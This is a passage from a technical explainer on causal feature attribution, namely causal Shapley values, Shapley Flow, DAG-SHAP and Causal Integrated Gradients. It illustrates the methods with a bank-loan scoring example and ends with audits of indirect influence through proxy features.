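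Heskes and colleagues object that an arrow with no effect can change asymmetric values. Their example is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 1/2. Knowing one input leaves the expected output at 1/2, while knowing both determines the output. When the output is 1, each input therefore gets 1/4.

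Suppose an analyst now draws an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second. The data and the function don't change, but asymmetric values now allow only one order, so the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1/2. Symmetric causal values stay at 1/4 each. The same problem arises beyond XOR with any joint effect, such as the bank's penalty, which goes to whichever feature comes last. Heskes and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values may be preferable when events follow a clear order in time, while symmetric ones are much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

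### The same data under four causal structures

Heskes and colleagues compare their four causal structures using a model that ignores one of its two features, like the bank's income-only formula, 50 + 3·x2. Tenure can then matter only through income. All four structures produce the same data. In each cell of the table, the first number is tenure's contribution and the second is income's.

| How tenure and income are linked | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
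|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: tenure raises income | 0, −12 | −9, −3 | −18, +6 | −9, −3 | −18, +6 |
| Fork: income lengthens tenure | 0, −12 | −9, −3 | 0, −12 | 0, −12 | 0, −12 |
| Confounder: something else affects both | 0, −12 | −9, −3 | −9, −3 | 0, −12 | 0, −12 |
| Cycle: each affects the other | 0, −12 | −9, −3 | −9, −3 | −9, −3 | −9, −3 |

The marginal and conditional columns never change, because neither method uses the graph. Tenure gets credit in both causal columns only where a longer tenure would raise income. Asymmetric conditional values are wrong in the confounder case because neither feature comes before the other, so both orders count, and the conditional value function treats the correlation as an effect.

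Obesity and sleep apnoea illustrate the last two rows. A genetic predisposition might cause both, or each might make the other worse. If a model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone, obesity should get indirect credit only in the second case.

### Two days at 13 °C

Heskes and colleagues tested their method on 2011 and 2012 data on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a tree model on seven features: the number of days since the start of the data, two variables for the time of year, and four for the weather. They assumed that the date affects the weather.

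On 10 October 2012 the temperature was 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December it was 13.27 °C and the model predicted 6,241. Both the temperature and the predicted rentals were low for October and high for December. Marginal values still gave almost the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature. Asymmetric values put most emphasis on the season. Symmetric causal values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and gave different explanations for the two days.

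The test shows that the choice of method matters for a realistic model, but not which explanation is correct. The marginal explanation is accurate about the program, which received nearly the same temperature twice. The case for causal values depends on what people consider normal, which differs between October and December. Heskes and colleagues appeal to norm theory from psychology, which holds that people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. They did not ask users which explanation they preferred, but they call for studies that do.

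### Where the causal graph comes from

With a complete graph and no hidden common causes, a program can calculate the causal value function by working through the features from causes to effects. It keeps the features in the coalition at the applicant's values and draws every other feature from its usual distribution given its direct causes. Few analysts have a complete graph, so Heskes and colleagues require the user only to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, as they did themselves with date and weather. This gives a chain graph, with arrows between groups and undirected links within them.

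For each group, the user must also judge whether its members are correlated because they share a common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one member changes the others only in the second case. In the bike test, Heskes and colleagues assumed a common cause for the two seasonal variables and mutual influence among the weather variables.

Causal values equal marginal values if all features form one group with a common cause, and conditional values if they form one group with mutual influence. So a user who explains real-world effects with a standard method also makes a causal assumption, often a less plausible one than a rough ordering. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) now offers symmetric and asymmetric causal values, for which the user specifies the ordering and the groups with common causes. Bucur (2025), who helped to develop causal Shapley values, considers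 even a partial graph useful for a SHAP analysis.

#### Discovering the graph from data

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to obtain the graph without an expert. They use the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link when a statistical test indicates that the two are independent given some set of other variables. It then works out as many arrow directions as the pattern of independence allows. Another algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Finally, the method multiplies each feature's causal Shapley value by its share of the total causal strength and rescales the results to restore efficiency.

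In one test, smoking and stress increased both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, while coffee had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of exactly zero, whereas Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95, compared with 3.24 for smoking. Zero correctly describes coffee's effect on cancer risk. But Kernel SHAP's result suggests that the trained model may well have used coffee to make its predictions, and if it did, zero is the wrong value for coffee's contribution to them.

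Multiplying by causal strength also seems hard to justify, because the causal value function already includes the indirect effects. Suppose the real outcome follows the bank's original formula. A year of tenure then has a total strength of 2 + 2·3 = 8, and a thousand euros of income has a strength of 3. Multiplying −15 and −3 by these strengths and rescaling gives about −16.7 for tenure and −1.3 for income. If the bank records income in euros, the strength of income drops to 0.003 and its contribution nearly vanishes, unless the analyst first puts the features on a common scale.

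Ng and colleagues measured a model's performance on two medical datasets as they added features in order of importance. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on the first, against 0.8589 for a version of conditional values, and 0.6271 on the second, against 0.6263 for Kernel SHAP. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. The test also measures predictive performance, so even larger differences would provide little information about causes.

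### What a wrong graph does to the explanation

Suppose the bank draws the arrow the wrong way and assumes that higher pay makes people stay longer. With the original formula, the symmetric causal values become −5 for tenure and −13 for income, instead of −15 and −3. If the bank assumes that a common cause explains the whole correlation, the values are −6 and −12. All three pairs add up to −18, and all three assumptions fit the same data, so the bank cannot detect a wrong graph by checking the sum. Asymmetric values change even more when the arrow is reversed, from −24 and +6 to −4 and −14.

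A hidden common cause can also inflate a real effect. For example, a professional qualification might raise people's pay and also help them keep their jobs. If only half of the link between tenure and income is causal, another year in the job raises income by 1,000 euros instead of 2,000. Tenure's value is then −10.5, with an indirect part of −4.5, and income's value is −7.5. An analyst who treats the full correlation as causal would report twice the correct indirect contribution.

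Causal SHAP assumes no hidden variables exist, and Ng and colleagues leave this problem and uncertainty about the graph to future work. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) allow hidden common causes in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, provided the graph and the data together still determine every effect the calculation needs. Their method requires the full graph, and they acknowledge that its results are sensitive to mistakes in the graph. A cautious analyst could calculate the values under every graph that experts consider plausible and report the range. For the loan, this would show that tenure's direct contribution is −5 or −6, while its indirect contribution ranges from 0 to −9.

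Even a correct graph may not produce the explanation that people expect. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused. If half of all applicants are men and half have good credit, independently of gender, the average approval rate is 1/4. Learning either that Alice is a woman or that her credit is bad reduces her chance to zero, so each fact gets a Shapley value of −1/8, even though the bank never checked her credit. Causal values are the same, because neither feature affects the other.

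Urbaniak and colleagues use the theory of actual causality, which varies a possible cause while keeping some facts fixed. Their method averages over different choices of these facts, and its scores depend on how the analyst weights those choices. One fact that can be kept fixed is that Alice did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have received the loan, so gender was the cause. This convincingly explains what happened, but it wouldn't help Alice predict the outcome of a new application, since a man with her credit record would also be refused.

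### Explaining the program or the world

Causal Shapley values use knowledge about the world to explain a program's output. The bank might instead want to explain a real outcome, such as whether an applicant repays. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values for measuring the contributions of causes to a quantity of interest. With Y as the real outcome, the value function is

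v(S) = E[ Y | do(X(S) = x(S)) ]

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* treats this as another name for causal Shapley values. The two formulas differ only in that one uses the outcome Y where the other uses the model's output f(X), but this can change the answer completely when Y causes one of the features.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient takes a blood sugar test for diabetes but has eaten breakfast, and the result follows

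blood sugar = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

where carbohydrates are in grams and diabetes is 1 or 0. A program that predicts diabetes from the test responds to a higher reading, so blood sugar gets a causal Shapley value for the program's output. For the disease itself, its do-Shapley value is zero, because in this example the arrow runs from diabetes to blood sugar. Parafita and colleagues prove that any feature with no direct or indirect effect on the outcome gets zero.

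Conditional values have a different problem here, which is that they give carbohydrates a negative value, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. A blood sugar reading of 129 is expected from a healthy person who ate 110 grams of carbohydrates or from a diabetic who ate 10, so once the reading is known, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Martin and Haufe remove this effect by observing the feature of interest while setting the others by intervention. Carbohydrates then get a value of zero, and blood sugar keeps its value as a sign of diabetes. Their method is a third option because it measures what can be learned about the outcome from a feature, not the effect of changing that feature.

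Do-Shapley values also leave part of a real outcome unexplained. Parafita and colleagues point out that the values add up to the difference between the expected outcome for a person with the given features and the average outcome, not to what actually happened. If people like the applicant repay 8,000 euros on average and the applicant repays 5,000, the features cannot account for the shortfall of 3,000. Under additional assumptions, Parafita and colleagues assign this amount to noise, which covers everything the features leave out.

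Two other papers from 2026 also target the real outcome. In August, Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, proposed a score that starts from a declared list of actions, each with a starting and a target level. It uses Shapley values to divide the actions' joint effect among them. In simulations with known effects, the average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when each action was assessed alone. The advantage disappeared when the actions did not interact, because each action then has the same effect regardless of the others.

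Georgiades and Varnava also compared a related score with SHAP on real data, from an experiment that offered unemployed people in Pennsylvania a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed, but second for explaining differences in the estimated effect of the bonus. The rankings measure different things, so the difference is not evidence that SHAP is wrong. The second ranking also doesn't show what would happen if someone's number of dependants changed.

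The second paper, by Flaxman and colleagues, is about whether changing a feature would change the outcome. They trained a network, FADO, on artificial datasets with known causes. For each feature in a new table of data, it estimates how much the outcome would change on average if an intervention moved that feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The user doesn't supply a causal graph, but the artificial datasets build in assumptions about which causal structures are likely. On new artificial data, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 for linear systems and 0.74 for systems with hidden common causes. For features with no effect, the average error rose from 0.02 in the linear systems to 0.17 in those with hidden common causes.

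FADO can detect a cause that acts entirely through another feature, as tenure would if it affected repayment only through income. However, its estimates are total effects averaged over a population. They do not separate direct from indirect effects or add up to one applicant's score.

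## Attributing a prediction to the links and paths of a causal graph

One number per feature cannot show which paths through the causal graph carried that feature's influence. The asymmetric causal explanation of the loan refusal assigns tenure −24 points, which combines tenure's direct effect with its indirect effect through lower income. The marginal explanation assigns income −12 points but does not show that the short tenure accounts for more than the whole shortfall in income.

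The routes are easy to separate in the bank's original formula because it is linear. The applicant's income, x2 = −4, is the sum of the −6 predicted from tenure and a remainder of +2 from everything else that affects pay.

| Route | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure → score | 2 · (−3) | −6 |
| Tenure → income → score | 3 · 2 · (−3) | −18 |
| Rest of income → income → score | 3 · 2 | +6 |
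| All routes | | −18 |

Three earlier explanations add up these routes in different ways. Marginal values group them by the last feature before the score, which gives −6 for tenure and −18 + 6 = −12 for income. Asymmetric causal values group them by the feature where they start, which gives −24 for tenure and +6 for income. Symmetric causal values split the −18 equally between the two features, which gives −15 for tenure and −3 for income.

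A feature's effects along different paths can also cancel out. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) describes a person in US census data whose age looked unimportant under three methods that score features. Age did affect the predicted income, but its effects along different links had opposite signs.

### Shapley Flow

Wang and colleagues give credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of its features. They treat each arrow as a channel that carries a feature's current value to the next feature or to the model. If an arrow fails, the feature at its end keeps using the value from the reference case.

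Cutting one arrow at a time can miss joint effects, just as replacing one feature at a time can. Shapley Flow therefore averages over many orders:

1. Start with every feature at its value in the reference case.
2. Change one source, meaning a node with no causes in the graph, to the applicant's value.
3. Send the new value along one outgoing arrow and follow it all the way to the score before using another arrow.
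4. Credit the change in the score to every arrow on that route.
5. Continue until every source has changed and every arrow has carried its new value, then average over all the possible orders.

With the 10-point penalty for having both low tenure and low income, whichever route from tenure comes second again gets the whole penalty. Averaging over the orders gives −11 for the direct route and −23 for the route through income. The part of income that doesn't depend on tenure adds 6 in every order, so the total is −28, as it should be.

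In the original formula, the arrow from tenure to income gets −18 and the arrow from income to the score gets −12. The two differ by the +6 that enters from the rest of income. The credit flowing into a feature always equals the credit flowing out, so any line that separates the sources from the score cuts arrows whose credits add up to −18.

Wang and colleagues use such lines to reinterpret the dispute over what should replace a missing feature. If the line is drawn just before the score, only the bank's formula counts as the model, and the result is the marginal values. If it is drawn just after the sources, the link between tenure and income is also part of the model, and the result is the asymmetric values. This reconciles those two kinds of explanation well, but conditional values fit less naturally, because reproducing them requires an artificial graph in which every feature influences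 an estimated copy of every other feature.

Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies four axioms. Three adapt efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom to arrows. The fourth, boundary consistency, requires an arrow to get the same credit wherever the analyst draws the boundary.

Shapley Flow made no errors when tested on linear models, where the correct direct and indirect effects are easy to calculate. The tests used random graphs and health data from 9,932 people. Marginal values were also exact for direct effects but missed the indirect ones. These results confirm that the method works as designed, but they follow from the arithmetic.

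In a more informative example, a nonlinear model predicted the risk of death for a 40-year-old, whom Wang and colleagues compared with a 35-year-old. Age had a marginal value of +0.10 and an asymmetric value of +0.16 on the model's logarithmic scale. Shapley Flow showed that the two differed because age also acted through blood pressure. The conditional value was −0.26, as if being older protected the person. Wang and colleagues trace this to the magnesium blood test, which on its own pointed to someone older than 40, so learning the person's real age lowered the predicted risk.

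They drew the graph themselves for this example and call it an oversimplification. The route through blood pressure is plausible, but the size of its contribution depends on untested arrows in the graph.

### Recursive Shapley values

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) assigns credit starting at the sources and moving towards the outcome. It first divides the total change among the sources with ordinary Shapley values. At each feature, it then calculates how much credit the feature would have received if one of its outgoing arrows had not passed on the change. A further Shapley calculation divides the feature's credit among those arrows.

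In an example from Singal and colleagues, two sources, X1 and X2, rise from 0 to 1, and

X3 = 5·X1, X4 = X2, X5 = X2, Y = X1 + X3 + 2·X4 + 2·X5

The outcome Y rises from 0 to 10. X1 accounts for 6 of these points, 1 directly and 5 through X3. X2 accounts for the other 4 points, with 2 through X4 and 2 through X5.

For linear systems, the method gives the same answer as path coefficients, which date from 1918. Its advantage appears when effects interact. If X2 = X1 and Y = X1·X2, raising X1 from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) points out that the natural direct and indirect effects are nevertheless both zero, because changing X1 along only one route leaves Y at 0. Recursive values give each route 1/2.

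They also settle the earlier case of a person whose income follows tenure exactly. They average the two possible divisions of the 34-point loss, which gives −11 and −23.

Singal and Michailidis prove that their method, recursive values, is the only one that satisfies four axioms: conservation of flow, equal credit for equivalent arrows leaving the same feature, no credit for redundant arrows, and linearity. Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies a different set of axioms, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose A and B both rise from 0 to 1, M = A + B, P and Q are both copies of M, and the score is P²·Q. The score rises from 0 to 8. Recursive values give 4 to each arrow leaving M, because changing P or Q alone leaves the score at 0. Shapley Flow gives 5 to the arrow towards P and 3 to the arrow towards Q. It changes A and B one after the other, so P and Q are already at 1 before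 the second change, and doubling P then raises the score more than doubling Q.

Recursive values are quick to compute for linear systems, but in general the computation grows exponentially with the number of arrows. Sampling helps only partly. Estimating the credit of one arrow from 900 samples took about 90 seconds in a graph with three layers of seven nodes, and about seven hours with five layers.

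### DAG-SHAP

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) proposed DAG-SHAP, which intervenes on single arrows of a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A DAG is a causal graph whose arrows never form a loop. Intervening on the arrow from tenure to income, for example, makes income respond to the applicant's tenure of −3, while the bank's program still receives the average tenure.

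An order of arrows is valid if every arrow into a feature comes before the arrows out of it. With Π as the set of valid orders, the contribution of an arrow a is

Ψ(a) = (1/|Π|) · Σ { E[ f(X) | do(arrows up to and including a) ] − E[ f(X) | do(arrows before a) ] }

where the sum runs over the orders in Π. A feature's contribution is the sum of Ψ over its outgoing arrows.

For the bank's original formula, DAG-SHAP assigns −18 to the arrow from tenure to income, −6 to the arrow from tenure to the score, and +6 to the arrow from income to the score. Shapley Flow assigns −12 to that last arrow. The values differ because tenure has always changed income before DAG-SHAP uses the arrow, so the arrow is credited only with the rest of income. The totals are −24 for tenure and +6 for income, the same as the asymmetric causal values.

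The loan has three valid orders, and the direct tenure arrow comes after the tenure-to-income arrow in two of them. When the penalty applies, counting the orders equally therefore gives the direct arrow two thirds of it, although nothing in the bank's rule justifies an unequal split. The routes from tenure get about −12.7 and −21.3, compared with −11 and −23 under Shapley Flow.

An arrow of zero strength can also change the result. Heskes and colleagues raised this objection to asymmetric values. In their exclusive-or example, such an arrow changes the asymmetric values from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2. With the same arrow, DAG-SHAP gives 1/6 and 1/3, so the effect is smaller but still present. Shapley Flow still gives 1/4 each if the second input has its own noise source.

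#### Four properties

Sun and colleagues argue for DAG-SHAP with four properties:

- Causality: contributions reflect the effects of "appropriate interventions", not correlations.
- Efficiency: the features' contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- Externality: a feature can earn credit by combining with the features it influences.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence, not for what it inherits from its causes.

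| Method | Causality | Efficiency | Externality | Exogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional Shapley values | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Symmetric causal values | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric causal values | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley Flow | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Recursive Shapley values | Yes | No | No | No |
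| DAG-SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a method satisfies these properties depends partly on how they are defined. Shapley Flow fails efficiency only if one adds the credits on every feature's outgoing arrows, which counts the −18 twice in the loan example. Its credits add up correctly across any line through the graph. Symmetric causal values use ordinary interventions but fail causality because Sun and colleagues consider it inappropriate to set a feature without first setting its causes.

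The exogeneity column also seems inconsistent. Marginal values give income −12, most of which it inherits from tenure, and Shapley Flow gives the same −12 to the arrow from income to the score. Yet the table lists marginal values as satisfying exogeneity and Shapley Flow as failing it. Sun and colleagues also criticise symmetric causal values for mixing a feature's own influence with inherited influence, but the table lists those values as satisfying exogeneity too.

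#### An intermediate feature's own part

Wang and colleagues add a noise source to every feature in their Shapley Flow experiments on real data, and their uniqueness proof relies on such sources, although according to Sun and colleagues, the method assumes that only features without causes have an influence of their own. For a continuous feature, the noise is the difference between its actual value and the value predicted from its causes, such as the +2 for the applicant's income. For a feature that is 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues treat the noise as a random number between 0 and 1. If the predicted probability of 0 is 30% and the person's value is 0, the noise lies between 0 and 0.3, so they draw several numbers from that range and average the results.

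The criticism no longer applies to Shapley Flow once noise sources are included. It is a stronger objection to recursive values, because Singal and Michailidis assume that all change begins at the sources and hold the noise fixed. If tenure is the only source in the loan example, their method explains the fall from 50 to 26 but not the applicant's actual score of 32. An analyst can fix this by adding the rest of income as another source.

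#### The maximum of two features

Sun and colleagues use a small example to show why arrows matter:

X1 = noise 1, X2 = X1 + noise 2, Y = max(X1, X2)

Both noises lie between 0 and 1. In the case to explain, X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, so both noises equal 1 and Y = 2.

In the baseline, both noises are zero. If an intervention sets X1 to 1 first, X2 also becomes 1 and Y rises from 0 to 1. Setting X2 to 2 then adds another 1. If an intervention sets X2 to 2 first, Y rises from 0 to 2, and setting X1 to 1 then adds nothing. The symmetric causal values are therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 for X1 and (1 + 2)/2 = 3/2 for X2.

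DAG-SHAP has three valid orders:

| Order | X1 → X2 | X1 → Y | X2 → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → Y, X2 → Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → Y, X1 → Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 → Y, X1 → X2, X2 → Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

X1 gets 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and X2 also gets 1. These are sensible values for each feature's own influence because the noise is never negative, so Y always equals noise 1 plus noise 2, and each adds 1. Shapley Flow with noise sources gives the same totals, but splits X1's credit into 1/4 for the direct route and 3/4 for the route through X2.

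The paper prints different numbers, 3/4 and 5/4 for symmetric causal values and 3/2 and 1/2 for DAG-SHAP, because it mixes two baselines. Sun and colleagues start from an output of 0, which assumes that both noises are zero. But after setting X1 to 1, they let noise 2 vary evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2, so they get an expected output of 3/2 instead of 1. If they had let the noises vary from the start, the expected output with nothing set would have been 1.

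| Baseline | Symmetric causal values (X1, X2) | DAG-SHAP (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both noises at zero | 1/2, 3/2 | 1, 1 |
| Population average | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Mixed, as printed | 3/4, 5/4 | 3/2, 1/2 |

Mixing the baselines adds one point to the total, and whichever step comes first receives it. An arrow from X1 comes first in every valid order, so DAG-SHAP gives X1 the entire extra point. The symmetric calculation gives half to each feature. (The paper also uses an expected output of 5/4 where the correct figure is 7/6, but this cancels out in X1's total.)

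The correction removes the support for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that X1 deserves more credit than X2. Their criticism of symmetric causal values still holds, because those values give X2 three times as much credit as X1 under either consistent baseline.

#### Experiments

Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on artificial data with four features, where X1 and X2 both influence X3 and X4 and the target is X1·X3 + X2·X4. They also used census data and a dataset on young men's wages. The figures are average distances from a benchmark for a neural network:

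| Method | Artificial data | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Symmetric causal values | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric values | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP was also closest to the benchmark for tree models, and repeated runs suggested that sampling error did not explain its lead. But the benchmark favours DAG-SHAP. Sun and colleagues built it by splitting a feature with several outgoing arrows into copies, one for each arrow, and adding up the copies' asymmetric causal values. DAG-SHAP does almost exactly the same thing, since it also treats each arrow separately and puts causes before effects. The experiments therefore show that the program estimates its own definition well, but they don't show that this definition is better than the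 others. They also leave out the two closest competitors, Shapley Flow and recursive values.

The computing time seems manageable. For a case with 100 features and 200 arrows, a run with 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on a large server, and the results of two runs differed by about 5%.

### Causal Integrated Gradients

Orders of arrows become impractical with thousands of features. In October 2026, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, adapted integrated gradients, which add up a model's slopes along a line from the baseline to the case. Their method splits each feature's movement along that line into the part its causes explain and a remainder. The contribution of feature i is

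R(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi · ∂xi/∂α dα + Σj ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj · ∂xj/∂xi · dxi/dα dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the direct term, ∂xi/∂α is the part of feature i's rate of change that its causes do not explain. Each indirect term multiplies feature i's total rate of change, dxi/dα, by the effect of i on another feature j and by the model's slope for j.

In the loan example, tenure gets a direct effect of −6 and an indirect effect of 3 · 2 · (−3) = −18, and income gets 3 · 2 = +6. These values match those of the three routes. Michiels and colleagues call the +6 income's direct effect, although the model's direct use of the income field contributes −12.

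The standard version follows indirect effects for only one step. If A affects B, B affects C, and the model uses only C as input, then B gets credit but A gets none. An extended version follows longer chains.

Michiels and colleagues tested Causal Integrated Gradients on artificial linear data with known causal effects. They gave the true causal formulas to their method and to causal Shapley values, then checked whether each ranked the features in the same order as the true effects. For features without causes, Causal Integrated Gradients was almost perfect and causal Shapley values were slightly less accurate. Ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did considerably worse.

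The new method took minutes to explain 100 cases, compared with hours for causal Shapley values. The computation needed for exact causal Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features, while the new method's grows at most quadratically. Ordinary integrated gradients is faster than both, but it does not use the graph.

The agreement is not very surprising for a linear model, because tenure has no causes in the graph and its two routes therefore add up to the total causal effect of −24 by definition. For income, which does have a cause, the results differ. Setting the applicant's income to −4 instead of the average lowers the score by 12 points, but the method gives income +6. The method still had the best ranking when Michiels and colleagues included features with causes, but the contribution it gives such a feature does not measure the effect of changing that feature. They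 acknowledge that the method may give intermediate features too little weight.

They also tested it on gene activity, where some genes, called transcription factors, regulate others. In simulated cells, the method was the best at finding the factors that drove development. In real blood cells exposed to the immune protein interferon-β, it ranked the responding factors higher than two graph-free methods did, but those methods were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed most. Both results make sense because a graph-based method moves credit from the affected genes to their regulators.

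### Judging routes separately

A person may accept some routes and object to others. Suppose a regulator allows banks to consider income but not tenure, because tenure penalises people who have taken time off to care for children. Only the direct route of −6 breaks this rule. Without it, the applicant would score 38, and the bank would still refuse the loan. If the regulator also objects to the pay the applicant lost through short tenure, removing the −18 as well brings the score to 56. A single contribution of −24 for tenure would not separate these two effects.

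Singal and Michailidis apply the same idea to an income model in which race, age and sex influence education, marital status and working hours. They mark the direct arrows from race and sex to income as unfair and measure how much of the change passes along them. Someone else might also object to the route from sex to income through working hours. The calculation can measure how much of the change passes along each route, but people have to decide which routes are acceptable.

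An arrow's total may not be enough for such a judgement. The −12 on the arrow from income to the score is the sum of −18 that began with tenure and +6 that did not. Shapley Flow calculates the contribution of each complete route before adding them up by arrow, so an analyst can report each route's contribution.

Attributing a prediction to separate routes requires a more detailed causal graph than computing causal Shapley values does. The analyst needs to know the individual arrows, not just the causal order of groups of features, because a route exists only if each of its arrows does. The analyst also needs a formula or a trained model that predicts each feature from its causes. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their method could work with a partial graph.

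If the bank assumes instead that higher pay makes people stay longer, the applicant's income predicts a tenure of −1, and the remaining −2 comes from elsewhere. Income then contributes −12 directly and −2 through tenure, and the rest of tenure contributes −4. The total is still −18, but the graph no longer contains the route from tenure through income, which had carried −18 by itself. The arrows from tenure and income into the score carry −6 and −12 under either graph, because they depend only on the bank's formula. Any judgement about why the applicant's income is low depends on the direction of the arrow between tenure and income.

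Michiels and colleagues measured how such mistakes affect their own method. Removing or reversing arrows made its results worse, but adding false ones did almost no harm, presumably because the fitted formulas can give a useless arrow a weight near zero. This is a reason to include a doubtful arrow when its direction is clear. Including extra arrows does not help with a hidden common cause, whose influence the method attributes to the affected feature itself.

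## Measuring the influence of an attribute the model never sees

Under redlining, American lenders refused loans to people in certain neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. A lender that deletes race from its data but keeps the postcode can still refuse many of the same loans, because in a segregated city the postcode is a proxy for race. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk et al., 2016) uses this case to explain why an audit can correctly find that race has no direct influence on a model and still miss the discrimination.

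Deleting the postcode as well does not fully solve the problem. The lender loses whatever else the postcode reveals about a loan, and other features may still carry information about race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a name on a CV can reveal gender by itself, while a browsing history can reveal it through many small clues.

### A career break in the loan example

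Suppose some of the bank's applicants, including the one it refused, took a career break to care for a child or a relative, and that a break lowers tenure by 1.5 years on average. The bank does not ask about breaks and uses its original formula.

| Route | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Break → score | Not an input | 0 |
| Break → tenure → score | 2 · (−1.5) | −3 |
| Break → tenure → income → score | 3 · 2 · (−1.5) | −9 |
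| All routes | | −12 |

Without the break, the applicant would have x1 = −1.5 and x2 = −1. The score would be 50 − 3 − 3 = 44, and the bank would approve the loan. So if the break affected this applicant as much as it affects people on average, the refusal depended on the break, even though the bank never asked about it.

The marginal Shapley values do not reveal this, because they would give the break 0.

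The −12 is the difference between the applicant's score and the score the same person would get without a break. If a third of all applicants took a break, the average score includes a third of the effect, or −4, so the break contributes −8 compared with the average applicant.

These figures rely on a causal graph, but an auditor often has only a dataset that records the attribute alongside the model's inputs. The audits described next try to measure indirect influence from such a dataset.

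### The gap that remains without gender

In a 2016 paper on input influence, Datta and colleagues trained four types of classifier to predict high incomes from census data, once with gender among the inputs and once without. They measured gender's input influence, which is how often replacing a person's gender with a random value changes that person's result. They also measured the gap between the shares of men and women the classifier put in the high-income group.

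| Classifier | Influence, with gender | Influence, without | Gap, with gender | Gap, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.036 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 0.044 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.312 |
| Decision tree | 0.023 | 0 | 0.302 | 0.377 |
| Random forest | 0.012 | 0 | 0.315 | 0.302 |

The gap stayed at about 0.29 for logistic regression after gender's influence had fallen to zero, and it grew for the decision tree. None of the four classifiers treated men and women alike, though a reader who sees a zero next to gender in a report could easily conclude that they did.

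The results for the arrests data were more mixed. Removing gender reduced the gap from 0.223 to 0.129 for the random forest, but it made almost no difference for logistic regression and increased the gap for the support vector machine. Deleting an attribute can reduce the gap, but an influence of zero does not show whether it did.

Datta and colleagues also randomised each input in turn and measured the gap between groups again, to find which inputs were responsible for it. In an income classifier that did receive sex as an input, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between the sexes by 0.09, compared with 0.07 for sex itself. Using a proxy can also narrow a gap. In the arrests data, drug history is correlated with race, but randomising it widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08.

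This test identifies the proxies that matter, but it gives no figure for the influence of an attribute that is missing from the inputs.

### Gradient feature auditing

Adler and colleagues obtain such a figure by altering the other features until nobody can predict the attribute from them. They then run the model on the altered data, without retraining it, and measure how much accuracy it loses. For a numerical feature such as tenure and an attribute with separate categories, the method works as follows:

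1. Divide the people into groups by the attribute, and rank each group's members by tenure.
2. At each relative rank, take the median of the groups' values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give everyone the value for their rank.
4. Do the same for every other feature.

Tenure then has the same distribution in all groups, people keep their order within their group, and the values change as little as possible. Adler and colleagues prove that if tenure follows a normal distribution with the same spread in two equally large groups, a standard statistical test can no longer distinguish the groups. The word "gradient" refers to removing the attribute's influence in steps, from none to all, not to a model's slopes.

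In the loan example, suppose a career break shifts the whole distribution of tenure down by 1.5 years and that of income down by 3,000 euros. The method raises the applicant's tenure by 0.75 years and income by 1,500 euros, which gives a score of 50 − 4.5 − 7.5 = 38. Applicants without a break lose 6 points. This removes the 12-point difference, but the bank still refuses the loan. The bank would approve it if the applicant were given the values of someone without a break.

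However, the method measures the loss of accuracy over a whole dataset, so it describes the model rather than a single decision and does not give the applicant's 6 points.

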